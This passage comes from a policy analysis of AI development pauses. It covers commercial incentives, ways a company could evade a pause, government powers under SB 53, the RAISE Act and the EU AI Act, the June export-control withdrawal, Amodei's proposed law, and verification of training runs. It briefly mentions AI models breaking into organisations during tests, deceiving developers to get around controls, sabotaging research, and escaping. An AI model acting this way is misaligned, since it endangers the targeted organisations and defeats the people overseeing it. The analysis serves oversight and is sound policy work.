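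Employees can apply this pressure only if they feel able to speak up. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made others more hesitant to do so, whatever the company's reasons were. A developer that wants its staff to report evasion needs to set up protections for them before any evasion occurs.

### Customers and reputation

Customers sometimes punish firms for restraint. After Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude on safety grounds, the US Defense Department cut its use of the model and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Limiting how a customer uses a model is different from pausing development, but the commercial danger is similar because a customer who dislikes a safeguard can buy from another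 firm.

Rivals also kept releasing models while OpenAI slowed down. On 1 September, OpenAI said that only trusted testers would initially get Astra's strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic meanwhile released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models that addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays from its security work but did not publish a figure for lost business, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the opening example's $2 billion is realistic.

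Reputation can work in the other direction. Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit, graded five developers on their published plans for containing a model that escapes. According to ZURB, OpenAI came first with three points out of five, mainly because it had paused work and described what it did. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. A wider comparison covered by Axios found a large gap between the leading three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and companies such as xAI and Meta. The companies at the bottom kept operating. A bad grade mainly hurts a developer whose staff or customers chose it for its caution.

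### Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day it announced the postponement and other measures, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The rise added roughly $190 billion to the company's value, but the evidence does not support the idea that investors were rewarding caution.

The delay was not entirely news, given the October prospectus, and other things happened that day. Anthropic joined the MSCI global share indexes at the close of trading, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds tracking an index must buy the shares in it. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*, cites an estimate that such purchases could exceed $19 billion in the first month. The German investor site aktiencheck.de, in *Anthropic Aktie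 Prognose* (2026), adds rumours of strong November sales and reports of a coming Anthropic announcement on encryption. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* mentions a wider recovery in AI shares.

The price had been unstable from the start. The shares had been on sale for only seven trading days, and figures in *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus* (2026) imply that they had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day. On 24 November, the day of the Axios report on employees' fears, they had fallen below their initial price of $83. Anyone who credits the delay with the later rise should, to be consistent, blame the employees' warnings for that fall, although technology shares in general were also falling that day.

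At most, the price shows that investors' fears about the delay did not outweigh everything else affecting it. That is mildly encouraging, but it is little evidence of how investors would react to a six-month pause, or to one that let a rival release a better model first.

### Forms of evasion

A company that finds a pause too expensive rarely needs to break its policy openly. It can avoid reaching the stop threshold on paper, or continue working in ways the pause does not cover. Both methods leave signs, although an honest company may sometimes show the same ones.

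| Form of evasion | Sign to look for | What an honest company could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Not testing | Staff rely on a model before anyone has test results for it | A dated test plan, written before training began |
| Testing weakly | Outsiders get much higher scores from the same model | Records of the time, tools and attempts that testers had |
| Redefining the threshold | The wording changes as a model approaches it, and the old wording would have required a stop | Results under both wordings |
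| Calling the work small-scale research | Total computing power for research hardly falls during the pause | A log of every run, including small ones |
| Keeping a model for internal use | The model does much of the company's work but never gets the checks required for release | A safety assessment as strict as the one for release |
| Writing one policy for the regulator and another for use | The two documents set different thresholds, or only the weaker one is enforceable | A public comparison of the two, clause by clause |

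An exemption for small-scale research is easy to exploit because a size limit usually applies to each run separately. A developer barred from one run of 100 units of computing power could start ten runs of 10 units and learn much of what it wanted to know. A cap on total computing power would prevent this. OpenAI and Anthropic both let smaller runs continue during their pauses in 2026. They may have had good reasons, but neither published how much computing power those runs used.

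Internal use is harder to judge. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2, the unreleased system its staff relied on, was one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release. This is a plausible account of ordinary research, but a company that wanted a powerful model's help without the scrutiny of a release would adopt the same arrangement. Outsiders can distinguish the two only by seeing what the model does inside the company and what checks it has passed.

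Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that Anthropic will submit one document for the law and follow another "for real". It is weaker evidence than that, because a company might reasonably promise more than the law requires and keep the extra promises separate. But the company can then drop the stricter promises without breaking the law, so a regulator should ask to see both documents and find out which one staff follow when they conflict.

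Developers can also stay silent about incidents. According to KTVU's list of incidents, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a security test in May. Google disclosed the break-ins in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. By contrast, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test runs in July and reported that Claude had broken into three organisations. Nobody can pause over an incident they don't know about, and journalists will find only some of them. In the opening example, raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50%, perhaps through an embedded evaluator or protection for whistleblowers, would halve the penalty needed.

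### The record on voluntary promises

Developers made many safety promises before 2026, and researchers have tried to count how many they kept. The most detailed attempt is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They examined eight commitments that the White House first obtained from AI companies in 2023, on matters such as outside testing, security and public reporting. They split these into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on each, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

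The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This matters for a pause because a thief who steals a model can continue work that its developer has stopped.

These scores are based on public evidence of what companies did. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found none, but most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The true figures are therefore probably higher. However, companies also got full credit for things they might have done without promising anything, so the scores are not evidence that the promises changed their behaviour.

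Promises to pause are even harder to assess. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, and much of their wording was too vague to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had complied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and there are no standard audits.

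Very few promises to slow or pause AI development have been tested. OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August 2026 when its framework required it to, which counts as a promise kept. Anthropic withdrew its original promise to pause in February 2026, before the promise had forced it to stop. A count of broken promises would show none for either company. Such a count should therefore list withdrawn promises separately and note how close the company was to having to act on them.

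### Are the pauses marketing?

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they slowed down in the summer of 2026, so they had a reason to look responsible. Reed Albergotti's Semafor article *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. A company could also describe its models as too dangerous to release partly because this makes them sound powerful.

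The effects on each firm are a better guide than its motives. OpenAI gave up training time, took on lasting monitoring work and cancelled a release, while Anthropic postponed its next model. The cost of that delay depends on how much the new model would have added to sales. Anthropic's third-quarter sales were about $184 million a day, according to figures in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*. If a six-week delay costs 5% of sales over that period, Anthropic loses about $390 million, and at 20% it loses about $1.5 billion. Both are large sums, but Anthropic had just raised $107 billion and could easily afford them.

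The announcements also count against a purely commercial explanation. Anthropic did not disclose its summer pause until afterwards, which a company pausing for publicity would be unlikely to do. To explain its September halt, OpenAI had to admit that its new security measures had failed, which was bad publicity. The argument is weaker for Anthropic's November measures, because the company announced them itself, in an essay that also proposed legislation, and nobody outside could check most of them.

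A pause would reduce risk by the same amount even if the company's motive were commercial. In the opening example, the company would pause if the benefit to its reputation were worth more than $1 billion. But if investors and customers can't tell whether it has really paused, it can get that benefit by announcing a pause while continuing to train, and avoid the $2 billion cost. To prevent this, an auditor would have to confirm that the training had stopped.

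## Government powers to order or review a pause

A government could send in such an auditor itself, or give the auditor's findings legal force. It could have four powers over a dangerous model: to be told about the model, to test it before release, to block its release and to stop its training. By December 2026, the power to be told about a model was common in the United States and the European Union, but neither had a law written to provide the power to stop training.

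| Power | US federal government | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be told | No general duty; developers may volunteer information under an executive order of June 2026 | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | AI Act, Articles 52 and 55 |
| To test before release | Only if the developer agrees, under the same order | None | No routine test; the European Commission may evaluate a model under Article 92 |
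| To block release | No general power; the Commerce Department can require a licence for foreign access, probably under the Export Control Reform Act | None | The Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93, and fine it for refusing |
| To stop training | None written for the purpose | None | None written for the purpose |

### State laws on notification

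SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer that made a firm promise to pause in its framework and broke that promise would therefore be breaking the law.

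Under SB 53, a developer can easily avoid breaking a promise in its framework by changing the promise first, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must also contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law does not require a developer to stop when a model reaches one.

SB 53 covers some internal use of AI models. A developer's framework must address the risks from that use, and the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of them, normally every three months. The law's main gap is its computing threshold, which a developer with better training methods could stay below.

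Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents involve injury, death or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have qualified only under that exception.

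Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate of about $184 million a day, Anthropic takes in $1 million in eight minutes. The fine could not deter a developer that stood to gain $1 billion by evading a pause, even if it was certain to be caught. The legal duty may still help employees and journalists, who can point out that a developer broke the law as well as its own promise.

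New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. In 2025 the legislature passed a stronger bill that prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that ban. The ban would have been the closest thing in American law to a stop threshold, though it applied to release, not training.

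Congress could override these laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft from around the start of June that would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach this level, so the Commission can learn of a large training run before it ends if the developer plans to offer the model in Europe. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

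A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to continue a model's development, release or use only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

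That promise covers training, so it is broader than anything in the American laws. But the developer still judges whether the risk is acceptable, as it does under its own safety framework.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, after giving the developer a chance to be heard. A company with sales of $184 million a day, or about $67 billion a year, could be fined about $2 billion. In the earlier example, a fine of that size would deter the company from evading a pause if its chance of being caught was above 50%.

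These powers are much weaker before a model reaches the market, because the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development up to that point. They may never apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission can also negotiate for access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June, two months before its enforcement powers began, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic to examine Mythos.

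### Testing by invitation

The Biden administration required developers to give the federal government information about their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and signed a voluntary replacement, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Agencies had 60 days to create classified tests of models' cyber skills, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

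The executive order sets a maximum of 30 days, so a developer that offered two days would still meet its terms. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, although some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

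The order has no procedure for a bad result. If the NSA found that a model was extremely dangerous, the developer could still release it on schedule. The tests also cover only cyberattack, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might pass through the process without anyone checking for that ability. Because the benchmarking is classified, a developer may struggle to use the government's threshold as its own threshold for stopping.

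Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the arrangement "voluntary in form" but stressed how much official machinery it created. That machinery could later support a compulsory system. Ten days after Trump signed the order, however, the Commerce Department blocked two models without using that machinery.

### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or provide them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

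The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic said that officials were worried about jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The company called the weaknesses minor and said that other developers' models shared them, which would mean the order punished one company for a common problem. Some observers suspected that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether the government was responding to a real emergency or acting on a grudge against the company.

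Just Security described the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. They had never issued one as broad as this, which covered every foreign national in the world.

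Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). The act also exempts export-control decisions from the usual public-notice rules and most court review. Anthropic therefore had no right to a hearing before the order took effect, and could have challenged it afterwards only on narrow grounds, such as a breach of the Constitution.

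Commerce later allowed Anthropic to supply certain trusted partners, then ended all restrictions on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

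It is still unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to additional safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it was unclear which changes or assurances persuaded officials. Another developer with a similar model could not have learned from the case how to avoid similar restrictions.

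The withdrawal also affected how companies respond to informal requests. DW reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which OpenAI initially did. Complying with such a request is formally voluntary, but a company may find it hard to refuse officials who have just forced a rival to withdraw its best models.

The letter did not order Anthropic to stop training any model. A similar letter about an unfinished model could slow the work by keeping foreign researchers away from it, but American staff could continue. Export control is therefore a fast and powerful way to stop a release, but a clumsy way to pause development before that point.

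Legislators could remove most of the arbitrariness from emergency pause orders without slowing them down. An order could take effect immediately but expire after, say, 14 days unless a panel outside the agency confirmed it. By then, the agency should have given the company written reasons and a chance to answer them, and told it what evidence would end the order. The agency could publish a version without the sensitive details. Nuclear operators know most of this before they start a reactor.

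### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

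The accord covers training, so it applies to more of the development process than the June order does. But it sets no threshold for stopping, and the auditor reports to the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) pointed out that it contains no penalties and does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

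The signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage in which they also left open turning the accord's steps into law. For a pause, the most useful addition would be to require the auditor to tell a government agency when a company has crossed its own stop threshold and kept working. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor, so six auditors could currently apply six different tests.

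### Amodei's proposal for a law

During 2026, Amodei went from proposing that the government be able to block model releases to proposing that it be able to block training. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which need government certification before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a set level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release over any of these dangers, subject to protections against political favouritism.

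His November essay goes further. Amodei outlined five elements that a law on frontier developers should contain:

1. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
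3. Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model could not help improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, writes that the second and fifth elements together come close to a licence to train. He considers this the essay's most far-reaching idea and the one that received the least attention. An agency could halt a training run because the developer's safeguards had fallen behind, without having to show that disaster was imminent.

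Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials do not make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The June withdrawal largely fits that description. Lifland supports the power to block but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature. He still prefers them to leaving the decision to companies that profit from continuing. Even so, a fair procedure would help by letting a company correct factual mistakes and a court check that officials had considered the evidence.

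The fourth element, the waiting period, is a form of pacing and requires less judgement. Lifland's group projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The group assumed the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement, however small.

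Amodei's wording is narrower, covering only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the law counted a 25% improvement as significant, a developer could finish a model every month that was 10% better than the last without triggering the wait. The third new model would be 33% better than the one the developer started with. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the latest one that has completed its wait.

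In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capability research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computing slows careful and careless companies alike. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project disagree because nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). They argue that companies might therefore continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

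The AI Futures Project points out another advantage of limits on computing: they apply equally to every frontier company, so officials cannot easily use them to punish one they dislike, as they could if they assessed each model separately. The June withdrawal strengthens this argument. But the group would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, if regulators could enforce it competently. Under a risk limit, a company that caught its model sabotaging research would have to withdraw that model, while a computing limit would let the company keep it in use.

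The group's illustrative limit is a 1% risk per month of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 42%. By comparison, aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The group knows its limit is high, and offers it as roughly what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

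As a quicker, simpler measure, the AI Futures Project suggests a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Auditors could check this without deciding which research was dangerous. The companies would keep earning money but could not train frontier models. Another option would let developers use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer version of Amodei's wait.

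### Who should set the limits

OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours after Amodei's November essay. It wants evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. It expects developers to set common standards. OpenAI also complained that it had to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether rivals were following similar rules.

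Parekh identifies enforcement as the main difference between Amodei's proposal and OpenAI's. Amodei wants Congress to create an agency that can stop a training run, while OpenAI named no government role, waiting period or penalty. OpenAI's plan could start sooner, and engineers could revise a standard faster than Congress could amend a law. But a developer could ignore the standard whenever it became expensive, and rivals who agreed to enforce it against one another might break antitrust law. Altman has also called for government guardrails, so the omission of government from one OpenAI statement does not mean the company opposes regulation.

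Others reject any slowdown imposed by law. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei's lengthy writing about aligning AI never addressed how to align the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also feared that the leading companies would write the rules and use them to shut out competitors. Trump has instead called for "tremendous self-regulation" and presented AI as a race in which second place may be worth nothing.

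Le Pogam's first objection is strong, because the June withdrawal shows what an agency can do when it doesn't have to explain itself. But Commerce used power it already had, without any AI law, so the objection supports limiting the agency's power more than having no agency. His second objection is weaker against a law that applies only to companies at or near the frontier, though a start-up that caught up with them would suddenly face the full cost.

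Other critics think Amodei's proposal is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Lifting the pause would require Congress to pass another law, so a divided Congress could prolong it indefinitely, much as officials prolonged the pause on gain-of-function research by missing their deadlines.

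Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked most of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would fight for it, and told readers to look at the company's lobbying. The only federal bill that Anthropic had supported, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. That is nearly the opposite of the November proposal. Amodei has since promised to make the new law one of his top priorities, and wants states to remain free to adopt stricter rules in most areas. Anthropic's response to a bill with all five elements will be better evidence of its commitment than either the essay or the October draft.

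Mowshowitz raised a more practical doubt about whether anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a reluctant company couldn't satisfy with empty paperwork. A law could partly address this by letting someone outside the company reject a report, and by keeping the work stopped until the company submitted an adequate one.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

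### Agreements between states

A national law cannot stop a training run abroad. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed to much less than a joint pause. In September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline provides only the first of the four powers between states. It could still prevent a disaster, for example by letting one government explain that an escaped AI agent, rather than its military, was attacking the other's networks.

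Lifland would go much further and favours an early American pause, partly because it might convince China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei also wants to negotiate, but from a position of strength, while developers keep working and export controls keep advanced chips from China.

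Any such agreement depends on what each side can check. Large training runs are fairly easy to find. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site would need about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellite images, electricity records and chip sales could help reveal it. Inspectors could then count the chips and repeat random samples of the recorded work to check that the records were accurate.

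Smaller training runs are harder to find. If better methods let a developer build the same model with a tenth of the computing power, 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts would be enough, and many ordinary data centres are that size. An agreement with a fixed computing limit would therefore cover fewer such runs each year unless the parties kept lowering the limit.

Inspectors would also struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work at a site they had found. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving customers, so the two can look similar from outside. To tell them apart with confidence, a government would need access to its rival's software and records, which the rival would probably see as a chance to spy. An agreement to shut down whole sites may be the easiest to verify, but it would also cut off their customers. All these checks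 would miss a stolen or secretly copied model, because it can run on far fewer chips than it took to train.
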